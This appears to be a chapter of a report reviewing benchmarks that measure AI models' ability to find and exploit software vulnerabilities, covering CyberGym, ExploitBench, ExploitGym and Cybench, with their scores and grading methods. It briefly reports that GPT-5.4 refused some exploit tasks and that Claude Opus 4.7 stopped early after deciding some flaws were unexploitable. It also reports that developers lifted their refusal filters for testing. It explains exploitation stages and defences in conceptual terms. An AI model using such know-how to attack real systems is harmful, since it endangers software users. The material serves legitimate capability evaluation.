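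Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym reliably indicates real-world skill, because the model with the higher score also found more new flaws. A comparison of only two models is weak evidence for that conclusion. The 34 discoveries are stronger evidence for a simpler claim, that models scoring around 20% on the benchmark could already find unknown flaws in software that OSS-Fuzz had been testing continuously.

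### From 20% to saturation

CyberGym soon became a standard test. Anthropic and the Chinese developers of the Kimi and GLM models have reported scores on it in the documents accompanying their new models.

The best score rose from about 20% to over 80% in roughly a year. *CyberGym*, a web summary of Anthropic's results, lists scores for four Claude models, each given one attempt per task. Claude Mythos 5 followed in June 2026 and scored slightly higher than all four, according to a review by CodingFleet. Later that month, OpenAI announced a still higher score for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security specialists, according to 快科技's Chinese news article *OpenAI“抓虫AI”登顶测试榜 能发现漏洞更能一键打补丁* (2026).

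| Model | CyberGym score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% |
| GPT-5, with long reasoning (300 tasks) | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% |

The test conditions for these scores were not identical, and the harness and limits can change a CyberGym score considerably. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain a fourfold increase.

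Progress then slowed sharply. Claude Mythos Preview scored 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, but the next two models in the table together added less than three points. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, still had a section on CyberGym. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 had dropped the benchmark "due to saturation".

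A score of 85.6% leaves about 217 tasks unsolved, some of which may be impossible or nearly so. A vague description can leave an agent guessing which flaw to trigger. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *SEC-bench Pro* that the paired test can also reject a good answer. If an agent reaches the right flaw by a new route that the developers' patch failed to block, its input crashes both the unpatched and patched programs, and the test counts it as a failure. Wang and colleagues corrected the 18 incomplete patches they knew about, which they had found by studying the output of much weaker models. Stronger agents may well find routes that those models missed.

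### Automated construction and wider tasks

Lee and colleagues also object that CyberGym makes the search too easy. Each program has a narrow entry point, built for fuzzing, that accepts a single input. An agent can sometimes succeed by repeatedly altering that input without understanding much of the code. The descriptions can also name the vulnerable function, which a person looking for new flaws would not know. SEC-bench, a benchmark of 200 vulnerabilities that preceded SEC-bench Pro, has the same weakness because it provides the sanitizer's crash report.

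SEC-bench Pro uses harder targets: the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, and the kernel, or core, of Linux. OSS-Fuzz's ready-made records were not enough for this, so Lee and colleagues used AI agents to do much of the work that took people hours in CVE-Bench. An agent receives an old bug report and its PoC, and rebuilds the program as it was at the time. It then runs the PoC and adjusts the build until the crash matches the one in the report. Automatic checks confirm that the PoC crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. This process produced 344 tasks.

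The researchers also changed the success check. They run each submitted PoC on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions, and a language model judges from the results whether the PoC triggered the right flaw. In the cases they examined, 99.1% of the PoCs that this judge accepted were valid, and it accepted 97.2% of the valid ones. The judge can recognise a new way of triggering a known flaw, but unlike CyberGym's test, it can make errors of judgement. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models that Lee and colleagues tested, solved 58% of the 344 tasks, while the open-weight model GLM-5 solved only 13.

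*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, keeps to the OSS-Fuzz flaws but gives the agent a broader task. The agent receives a project's code with no description of the flaw, and has to find a flaw, produce an input that triggers it, and write a patch. The patch has to stop the crash without breaking the rest of the program, so every task also needs tests of the program's normal functions. An AI agent found and ran the tests that each project's developers had written, and an expert then reviewed the results and rejected about a quarter of the tasks that reached this stage. The benchmark started with 615 tasks and has since grown to 920, from 139 projects.

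Given a PoC and the crash report, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an acceptable patch for 82% of the initial tasks. When it had to find the flaw itself, it completed only 19%, within limits of 90 minutes and $10 per task. GPT-5.4, a newer model, completed 66% of the enlarged set under the same limits. It caused a crash in 68% of the tasks, so it nearly always fixed the flaws it found.

Large programs often contain several flaws, and Shi and colleagues count any of them as a success in CyberGym-E2E. Agents usually do not find the one on record, and GPT-5.4 found and fixed it in only 22% of the tasks. Accepting any flaw is a sensible way to measure how useful an agent would be to a project's developers, but it means that the 66% cannot be compared with a CyberGym score, which requires one particular flaw.

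A small fraction of the successful patches only blocked the crash where the sanitizer had reported it and left the underlying mistake in place. These patches passed every automatic check, and Shi and colleagues recommend that people review such patches before using them.

### What the two designs leave out

CVE-Bench's main weakness is its size. It has 40 tasks, so a single vulnerability changes the score by 2.5 percentage points, and each new task takes hours of expert work to add. All of the tasks come from six weeks of CVE records, and none involves closed-source commercial software. Its strength is that a success looks much like a real attack. The agent works on a running service from outside and passes only if it steals data, takes over an account or does some other recognisable harm.

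CyberGym has many tasks, but they cover a narrower range of flaws. Sanitizers detect mistakes such as misused memory, but they would miss the WordPress plugin's failure to check permissions, because nothing crashes when a stranger deletes the plugin's data. The benchmark therefore lacks flaws in a program's logic and most flaws in web applications. Fuzzers found every flaw in the collection, so it also contains none that only careful reading of the code would reveal.

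More importantly, a crash in CyberGym does not show that an attack would work. The sanitizer often stops the program, and the ordinary version, which has no sanitizer, might keep running after the same input. Some flaws, such as attempts to use a memory address that was never set, can usually only stop a program. Others could let an attacker take control of it, but CyberGym gives the same credit for both. An attacker would also need to deliver the input through a real application instead of an entry point built for testing.

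Anthropic's own tests suggest that counting crashes can hide differences in models' ability to write exploits. The company's September system card describes an evaluation on about 830 entry points from OSS-Fuzz projects, in which a model has to find a flaw in fully patched software and take it as far towards an exploit as it can. Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 each achieved at least a crash in 79% to 80% of trials. But Opus 5 gained control over what the program did next in 4 cases, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 17 for Mythos 5.1.

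## How do benchmarks tell a crash from a working exploit?

CyberGym gives full credit for a crash. Two benchmarks from May 2026, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, instead require a model to turn a known flaw into control over the program. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and records how far the model gets with each. ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in a much wider range of software and records only whether the model succeeded.

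### Why control is harder than a crash

Most of the flaws in both benchmarks are memory-safety flaws, like the one in the hotel safe, and triggering them usually causes accidental damage. The program finds nonsense where it expected data, and the operating system stops it. To open the safe with forty digits, the guest would need to know what the extra digits overwrote, whether any of that data affected the lock, and which digits would change the data without crashing the program first.

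People who write exploits therefore work in stages. They first turn the flaw into a primitive, which is a small, dependable ability such as reading or changing memory at a chosen location. By combining primitives, an attacker may be able to make the program run the attacker's own instructions. This is called arbitrary code execution, and it lets the attacker do anything the program has permission to do.

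Modern software has defences that obstruct these stages without removing the flaw. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts a program's code and data in different places in memory each time the program starts, so an attacker cannot know in advance where anything is. A stack canary is a secret value stored beside sensitive data, and the program stops itself if the value has changed. V8 has a sandbox, which confines a web page's JavaScript objects to one region of memory so that a mistake in handling them does not expose the rest of the program. With these defences on, an input that could otherwise take over a program may only crash it.

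### ExploitBench: 16 capabilities in five tiers

Earlier benchmarks scored exploitation as a single pass or fail, so they could not show where a model had stopped. This is the main criticism Lee and Brumley (2026) make in *ExploitBench*. They chose V8, Google's JavaScript engine, because it runs on billions of devices and is notoriously hard to exploit. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of a V8 flaw against the version in current use, even if the flaw is already public.

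For each flaw, the model receives a short description, the patch, V8's source code, and compiled copies of the engine with and without the patch, but no PoC. It can alter and rebuild its own copy of the engine to study the flaw, but the benchmark grades every submission on untouched copies. The model may submit any number of times. After each submission, the benchmark reports only which of 16 capabilities the model has demonstrated, and credit for a capability lasts for the rest of the run.

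The capabilities form five tiers, with tier 1 at the top:

| Tier | Capabilities | What the model has to show | How the benchmark checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: reaching the flaw | 2 | The submission runs the function and the lines that the patch changed | A special copy of V8 records which lines ran |
| 4: triggering it | 3 | The flaw has a visible effect, such as a crash | The grader compares what happens in the vulnerable and patched copies |
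| 3: control inside the sandbox | 4 | The model can locate and forge JavaScript objects, and read and write memory within the sandbox | The grader sets random challenges, such as reading back a hidden number |
| 2: control outside the sandbox | 5 | The model can work out where parts of the program are in memory, and read and write anywhere in it | More random challenges, now outside the sandbox |
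| 1: control of the program | 2 | The model can redirect the program to a given place, and run code of its own | The grader picks a random place, and requires an action that ordinary JavaScript cannot perform |

The comparison with the patched copy works much as it does in CyberGym. The upper tiers need a different check, because a model could print the expected answer or reuse an address it had seen once. The grader therefore runs each submission three times, with new secrets and a different memory layout each time, and credits a capability only if the submission passes every round. An audit of 615 runs found 429 submissions that contained a fixed address, and none earned credit for it.

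This rule makes a success more convincing, but it also rejects an exploit that works two times out of three, which might be enough for a real attacker who could try again.

Each run lasts at most 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley set no limit on money or time, because either would penalise a model for its developer's prices or slow servers. Each model had three runs per flaw, and a capability counted if the model demonstrated it in at least one run.

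### How far the models got

All nine models tested ran the patched lines or function for at least 38 of the 41 flaws. They had the patch, so this mostly required reading it. They differed far more in what they did next. The table shows the number of flaws for which each model demonstrated at least one capability in each tier. The last column counts only arbitrary code execution.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Control outside the sandbox | Arbitrary code execution |
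|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a second variant of the test, where the harness sent the model extra prompts during the run, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 16 flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account of the tests, puts Mythos Preview's total across both variants at 21 of 41. No other model achieved code execution in either variant.

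GPT-5.5 came closest, demonstrating nearly everything except code execution for one flaw. It completed that last step when the researchers ran it in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness. According to Cheng and colleagues, the benchmark's public leaderboard later credited a model in a proprietary harness with exploiting two flaws.

For most of the public models, the main obstacle was either building a first primitive or getting out of the sandbox. Mythos Preview gained control inside the sandbox for 35 flaws but got out for only 21 of them. The sandbox stopped it in the other 14 cases, or 40%, so this was the biggest obstacle for Mythos Preview too. Lee and Brumley write that the model faced no such obstacle, but they base this on the 21 flaws for which it had already left the sandbox.

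The tests also showed that a flaw can be exploitable even if it rarely causes a crash. V8 speeds up JavaScript by translating it into machine code as it runs, and some of the flaws are mistakes in that translation. These rarely caused a crash because the engine produced faulty code without immediately misusing memory. Mythos Preview still achieved code execution with three of them.

Lee and Brumley think the weaker models failed because they lacked the necessary reasoning, not because they ran out of turns. As decent evidence for this, the failed runs ended at widely varying points instead of clustering at the 300-turn limit. Lee and Brumley also argue that each step takes about ten times as many turns as the last, but their own turn counts contradict this. Mythos Preview usually controlled memory inside the sandbox by about turn 60 and achieved code execution between turns 110 and 200.

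The turn limit may matter more for later models. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol beat the more specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber at 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600.

Some of the exploits impressed the benchmark's creators. For one flaw, published exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Cheng and colleagues report that Lee had once discussed the same approach with the author of an earlier exploit, and that the two had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per run in the main variant, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5.

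The published accounts disagree about who ran the Claude models. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran them and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results. Lee and Brumley write that they ran all the experiments themselves. This discrepancy is a reason to repeat the experiments independently, though automatic grading leaves less room for favourable interpretation than a human or model judge would.

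### ExploitGym: a flag behind the flaw

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader. It contains 520 flaws in ordinary programs from 161 OSS-Fuzz projects, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Many of the flaws in ordinary programs come from CyberGym, which Zhun Wang also led. The researchers had to rebuild those programs without sanitizers, which would have stopped any exploit at its first memory error.

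In ExploitGym, the model receives the source code and build instructions, a description of the flaw, a PoC that triggers it, the compiled program and the script that launches the program. Because the model already has a PoC, the task begins roughly where a successful CyberGym task ends. The model does not receive the patch by default, whereas ExploitBench supplies the patch but no PoC.

Most of the PoCs came from bug reports and testing services. When a flaw had none, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one and the researchers checked it by hand. Some of the kernel flaws had published exploits, which the researchers cut down so that they only triggered the flaw.

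The model studies the program in its own container and attacks a second copy on a separate target, which it can restart at any time. The target contains a flag that the environment generates when the test runs, so the flag cannot appear in training data or published solutions. For ordinary programs and V8, only code running inside the target program can fetch the flag. For the kernel, the model starts with very few permissions in a virtual machine and must gain kernel privileges to read the flag from a disk.

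A correct flag proves unauthorised code execution, but the model may have exploited a different flaw from the intended one. A second AI agent therefore reads the record of each attempt that produced a correct flag, and the attempt counts only if the agent judges that the exploit used the intended vulnerability.

To test the judges, two of the researchers labelled 58 attempts by hand. GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 56. Usually both models judged each attempt, and people settled the disagreements. For the attempts by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic helped to run, Claude was the only judge. In the trial, Claude wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 attempts that it should have rejected. At that rate, Mythos Preview's score would be about five too high, not enough to change the ranking.

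Every model had one attempt of up to two hours per task, in a harness recommended for it. The main test ran with the defences off. OpenAI and Anthropic also lifted the filters that normally block such requests to their models. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

### Results with the defences off and on

Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 vulnerabilities (17%), GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%), and Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15 (2%). The researchers then switched on the standard defences and repeated every task that a model had solved. For ordinary programs, these defences were ASLR and stack canaries; for V8, ASLR and its sandbox; and for the kernel, its own version of ASLR and tighter limits on what an unprivileged user can reach.

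| Model | Ordinary programs (of 520) | V8 (of 185) | Linux kernel (of 193) | Total | Total with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

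The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. They stopped every exploit from the four weakest models, so those models' scores in the main test are a poor measure of the danger they pose to well-protected software. The success counts with defences on are probably slightly low, because the researchers did not retry tasks that a model had failed with defences off.

GPT-5.5 succeeded on more kernel flaws than Mythos Preview, both with the defences off (22 to 12) and on (8 to 3). Mythos Preview did better on V8, where it still succeeded on 17 flaws with the defences on, compared with three for GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues regard success on the kernel as an especially strong sign of skill because many programs share the kernel's memory, which makes its layout hard to predict, and many kernel flaws depend on split-second timing that an attacker cannot fully control.

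Turning a PoC into an exploit can take a lot of work, as one of GPT-5.4's successes shows. The PoC for a V8 flaw was five lines long and crashed only a version of the engine made for debugging. In the ordinary version, it produced a harmless error message. GPT-5.4 worked out why the error occurred, found a different input that made the engine read the wrong memory, and built on that step by step until it achieved code execution. When the researchers turned the defences back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer achieve code execution.

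A failed attempt is harder to interpret than a success. Some of the 898 vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit, and the benchmark has no complete set of known exploits to show which. Together, the models exploited 239, counting some longer runs, so at least that many are exploitable. Other failures have little to do with skill. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was unexploitable, which helps explain why it scored below the older Opus 4.6.

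The time limit constrained only the strongest models. When the researchers extended it to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours.

### Newer scores are not directly comparable

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for approved security researchers. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The 48.5% is not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 17% in May because the test had changed in the meantime.

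GPT-5.5 shows by how much. It exploited 13% of the vulnerabilities in the original test, yet OpenAI gave its score as 25.95% in June, as reported in VPNCentral's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*. OpenAI's later scores do not line up with its June figures either:

| Model | ExploitGym score | Test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | Wang and colleagues, May |
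| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues, May |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.95% | OpenAI, June |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | OpenAI, June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | OpenAI, September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | OpenAI, September |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% | OpenAI, November |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | OpenAI, November |

In August, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5-Cyber and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, in a new implementation of ExploitGym that it had built itself, and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher. The June scores therefore can't be compared directly with the later ones, even though GPT-5.5-Cyber appears to lead by seven points.

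According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol also removed the six-hour time limit, which was three times as long as the original. OpenAI says both models work fast enough that this makes little difference. Most defences were probably off, as in the original, since OpenAI calls ExploitBench harder partly because it leaves more of them on.

In its August and September announcements, OpenAI did not give the number of tasks or explain whether a flag counts if the model exploited the wrong flaw. In the original test, GPT-5.5 captured flags on 210 tasks (23%) when exploits of other flaws are included, which is close to OpenAI's 25.95%. A looser rule might explain much of the gap between OpenAI's score and the stricter original one, though the longer time limit might as well.

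The safest comparisons are between models in the same test. GPT-6 Cyber's score is about 51% higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber's, and GPT-6 Astra's is 40% higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which are large gains within a few months. If OpenAI used all 898 tasks, a score of 48.5% would mean about 435 exploits, far more than the 239 that all the models combined produced in May.

GPT-6 Astra already scores 100% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 78.5%, according to OpenAI, which again used its own implementation. Since 78.5% of 41 flaws is not a whole number, OpenAI probably averaged over several attempts, whereas Lee and Brumley counted the best of three. An average is the stricter measure, which makes the perfect score more impressive. OpenAI also built a harder test from 20 V8 flaws it collected from June to August 2026, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%.

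### Graded tiers or a single result

With V8's defences on, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 44% of the flaws in ExploitBench but only 9% of the V8 flaws in ExploitGym. The gap is partly because ExploitBench allowed three runs and supplied the patch, but the choice of flaws probably matters more. Cheng and colleagues write that ExploitBench's flaws come from the V8 Exploit Tracker, which suggests that people had already exploited many of them. ExploitGym includes many flaws found by automated testing, and the models did worse on those than on flaws reported by people. So neither percentage is the chance that a model can exploit a new V8 flaw.

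Graded tiers are most useful for models that cannot yet finish an exploit. If ExploitBench had recorded only code execution, eight of its nine models would have scored zero. The tiers separate Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gained some control inside the sandbox for 16 flaws, from Kimi K2.6, which triggered 16 flaws but went no further with any. In ExploitGym, Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited only two of the 185 V8 flaws, even with the sandbox off. A developer that saw only the ExploitGym result could easily underestimate how close the model was to a working exploit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their pass mark misses this kind of partial progress.

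A program can check each tier, so ExploitBench needs no AI judge, and the same submission should get the same grade every time.

The disadvantage is that someone has to build those checks for each kind of target. ExploitBench's grader includes about 1,000 lines of code added to V8, and its tiers are specific to V8's sandbox. A flag works almost anywhere, so ExploitGym could cover browsers, kernels and 161 other projects with one basic test. The flag test also accepts any route to code execution, while ExploitBench rejects some genuine exploits, such as those that run code in a secondary part of the engine instead of the main one.

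Counting capabilities can also mislead. A model can have 14 of the 16 capabilities and still lack the only two that matter to a victim. Credit also accumulates across submissions, so a model can collect several primitives without ever combining them. The number of flaws at each tier is therefore more informative than the average number of capabilities.

Even the top tier is not a complete attack, because code execution in V8 gives an attacker control of roughly one browser tab, not the whole computer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, yet OpenAI wrote in its system card that the model could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out an attack on a hardened target from start to finish without help.

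## What do capture-the-flag challenges measure that vulnerability records do not?

When a model fails a task in ExploitGym, the flaw may not have been exploitable. Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges avoid this problem because they are built to be solvable. Their creators plant a mistake in a small program or an encrypted file, hide a flag behind it, and make sure that exploiting the mistake reveals the flag. The challenges also test skills that benchmarks built from CVE records mostly leave out, such as breaking encryption and recovering deleted data.

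MOTP, a challenge from a Hong Kong contest, is a typical example. It is a login page that asks for a name, a password and three one-time codes. The author left the name and password in the source code and made a mistake in the part that checks the codes. Contestants receive a copy of the code with a dummy flag, then have to log in to the real server to see the true one.

### Cybench: 40 tasks from four contests

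In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected MOTP and 39 other challenges from professional-level contests held between 2022 and 2024, whereas earlier collections had used contests for school and university students. The researchers chose recent contests so that fewer tasks would be in the models' training data. They also checked how many of each contest's challenges still worked, how easy they were to run, and how good the published solutions were.

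Sixteen of the tasks involve cryptography, eight involve web security, and six involve reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Four involve forensics, such as recovering hidden information from files, and four are miscellaneous. Only two require contestants to take control of a program, which is the category closest to ExploitGym.

The researchers wrote a solution script for every task, and an automatic system ran each script to confirm that it produced the flag. In the standard test, an agent had 15 steps to find the flag.

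Most of the tasks were too hard for the models of 2024, so the researchers also divided each one into subtasks, questions with short answers that lead towards the flag. For MOTP, the first four questions are about the leaked password and the faulty check, and the answer to the fifth is the flag. GPT-4o answered four of the five correctly. Subtasks allow partial credit, as the tiers in ExploitBench do, but each question also gives the model a hint about where to look.

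### Human solving time as a measure of difficulty

Contest authors usually set a challenge's points before anyone has tried it. Zhang and colleagues wanted a measure of difficulty based on how people performed, so Cybench uses first solve time, the time the first human team took to find the flag. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

Some of these times are more reliable than others. Two of the contests announced each first solution automatically. For the largest contest, HackTheBox, the researchers used the fastest time among the eight teams that had solved every challenge, so they may have missed a faster team that hadn't solved them all. MOTP's time of 52 minutes is an estimate, based partly on the organisers' description of the challenge as easy.

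Solving time is also counted from when the organisers release a challenge, not from when a team begins work on it, so a task that most teams leave until last will look harder than it is. The number of teams matters too, because the fastest of HackTheBox's 4,493 teams is likely to be quicker than the fastest of the 831 at Glacier, another of the contests.

Even so, first solve time predicted the models' results well. With one attempt per task and no subtasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most at launch, seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%). GPT-4o solved five, and Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1-preview solved four each. Between them, the eight models solved 73% of the tasks that the first team had solved within 11 minutes, and none of the tasks that had taken longer.

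The models ranked differently on the subtasks. o1-preview answered 47% of them correctly, more than any other model, while GPT-4o answered 29% correctly. Much of that gap arose because GPT-4o submitted answers to only 49% of the subtasks, compared with 78% for o1-preview. The answers they submitted were right about equally often.

### The NYU CTF benchmark

*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) is larger, with 200 challenges from CSAW, an annual security event at New York University. They date from 2017 to 2023 and cover the same six categories as Cybench. The researchers started with 568 challenges and kept those they confirmed by hand to work. The difficulty ratings are less objective than Cybench's because they rest on the points, from 1 to 500, that the challenges' creators assigned.

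At launch, five models each had five attempts per challenge. GPT-4 solved about ten of the 200 challenges, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 solved about eight each, and the two open-weight models solved none.

Shao and colleagues also compared the models with the human teams. In the 2022 final, Claude 3 would have scored 1,500 points, more than the median of 1,321 for the 53 teams. Solving three of the hardest challenges is enough for 1,500 points, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Claude 3 scored nothing in either round of the 2023 contest. Published solutions may have helped it with the older challenges.

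### How the contest suites became saturated

Cybench went from very hard to fully solved in under two years. The table combines the launch result with a score from TakeoverBench (a website that tracks dangerous AI capabilities) and results from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Cybench score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
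| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | TakeoverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | Anthropic |

Anthropic used only 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks, for technical reasons, and Mythos Preview solved each of them in all ten attempts. According to AI World, a website, Anthropic had already called Cybench saturated in its system card for Opus 4.6. In the Mythos Preview card, it wrote that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the best models, and that it might stop reporting capture-the-flag results.

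Results on other contest suites followed a similar trend. In 2025, the security company Irregular tested Claude Opus 4 on 48 challenges, mostly from the usual contest categories, and the model solved 31 (*From Scripts to Strategy*). On the NYU benchmark, Fan and colleagues measured a success rate of 30% per attempt for the open-weight model Kimi-K2.5 in a simple harness, and 55% with their self-revising system. By November 2026, scores above 80% had become common on the NYU benchmark and Cybench leaderboards, according to an article by the Chinese news outlet 机器之心, *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026).

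Saturated tests can make unequal models look alike. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gives this as one reason some people thought GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview. Scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

Some security companies had given up on public tests earlier. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, considered them all "totally saturated" by late 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). That was probably an overstatement, since Claude Opus 4.5 solved only about half of CyberGym.

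Anthropic replaced contest challenges mainly with tests on real software. Besides CyberGym, the Mythos Preview card includes a test on Firefox 147. The model receives 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the browser and has to turn one into code execution in a copy of the JavaScript engine without the browser's outer defences. By September, Anthropic was naming four tests in the summary of its Claude Mythos 5.1 card: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the Firefox test and one on OSS-Fuzz projects. Government testers have also turned to simulated networks, such as the corporate network that models attack in 32 steps in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute.

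### Contest tasks and real vulnerabilities compared

| | Contest tasks | Real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of a solution | The author guarantees one | Depends on the benchmark. CVE-Bench has an exploit for every flaw, but ExploitGym does not |
| Size of the code | Often a few files (eight for MOTP) | Often very large (a median of 1,117 files in CyberGym) |
| Variety of skills | Wide, including cryptography and forensics | Usually narrower, such as web attacks or memory-safety flaws |
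| Human reference times | Available from the contest | Rare, and usually from separate studies |
| Write-ups | Organisers and contestants often publish full solutions | Advisories and patches are common, but complete exploits are less so |

A capture-the-flag contestant who gets stuck knows there is something left to find, because the challenge is guaranteed to have a solution, whereas someone with a real crash has to decide whether it is worth pursuing. The Firefox 147 test measures this judgement. Mythos Preview kept returning to the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes it started from, because they were the easiest to exploit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better when Anthropic removed those two flaws. Anthropic suggests, from a few transcripts, that Sonnet 4.6 had been wasting effort on them because it could recognise them as promising but could not exploit them.

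Contest challenges use small programs and always have a solution, which probably explains much of the gap between contest scores and exploitation scores. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly every Cybench task that Anthropic ran, but only 2% of ExploitGym. Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench and 17% on ExploitGym. The mix of skills also matters, because few Cybench tasks involve taking control of a program.

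### The case for keeping contests

Contest tasks are easy to score because the agent either has the flag or does not, and the same check works for a broken cipher, a website and a deleted file. Daniel Kang, in whose laboratory Zhu and colleagues built CVE-Bench, gave this as one reason earlier researchers had relied on contests. He said attacks on real applications are much harder to grade. For example, a security tester can harmlessly prove access to a database by telling it to sleep for a moment, but a grader that searched the logs for "sleep" would also count a failed login by a user with that name. Flag-based grading can still produce errors. Anthropic had to correct some of its earlier Cybench scores because its grader had rejected successful submissions.

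Contests also allow a direct comparison with people. Anthropic has entered Claude in live security competitions, where human teams attempt the same challenges. Another advantage of a live contest with new challenges is that nobody has published the answers yet.

Capture-the-flag challenges are worth keeping mainly because they test a wider range of skills than benchmarks built from vulnerability records. A model that could break badly implemented encryption or reconstruct an intrusion from network recordings would get little credit for those skills in CyberGym or ExploitBench. Cybench can no longer rank the best models on these skills, but harder contest tasks could.

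### The case against: artificial targets

Zhu and colleagues object that contest tasks are too unlike real attacks. A contest task has one goal, while an attacker facing a real web application has to work out what might be wrong with it and choose among several kinds of damage.

Cybench's agent, using GPT-4o, exploited only one of the 40 vulnerabilities in CVE-Bench, even with a description of each flaw. With an earlier version of GPT-4o, it had solved seven of 40 tasks on Cybench, with half as many steps and three attempts instead of five.

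This result is stronger evidence about the agent than about contests, since other agents did much better with the same model. The Cybench agent tended to scan every port (a numbered channel through which a computer accepts connections) on the target, although the instructions named the right one. The agent's Cybench design also keeps only the last three steps in memory, which probably makes a long search harder.

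Later results support the idea that exploration was the difficulty. Fan and colleagues tested two agents using Kimi-K2.5. With a description of the flaw, the Cybench agent scored 30% and T-Agent, the team of specialised agents, scored 37.5%. Without one, the gap was wider, at 22.5% against 35%.

A test built from real vulnerabilities can also be unrepresentative. Kang said his laboratory's earlier agent had exploited up to 60% of a set of 15 real vulnerabilities without being told what they were. On CVE-Bench, which takes its vulnerabilities from a fixed range of dates, the rate was about 10%.

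Most contest suites are also artificial in that nobody defends the target. CyberArena, a newer benchmark, uses the attack-and-defence format, in which each side attacks the other's services while repairing its own. Of its 40 challenges, 26 are based on real vulnerabilities. A match has three 20-minute rounds, and repairs carry over between rounds.

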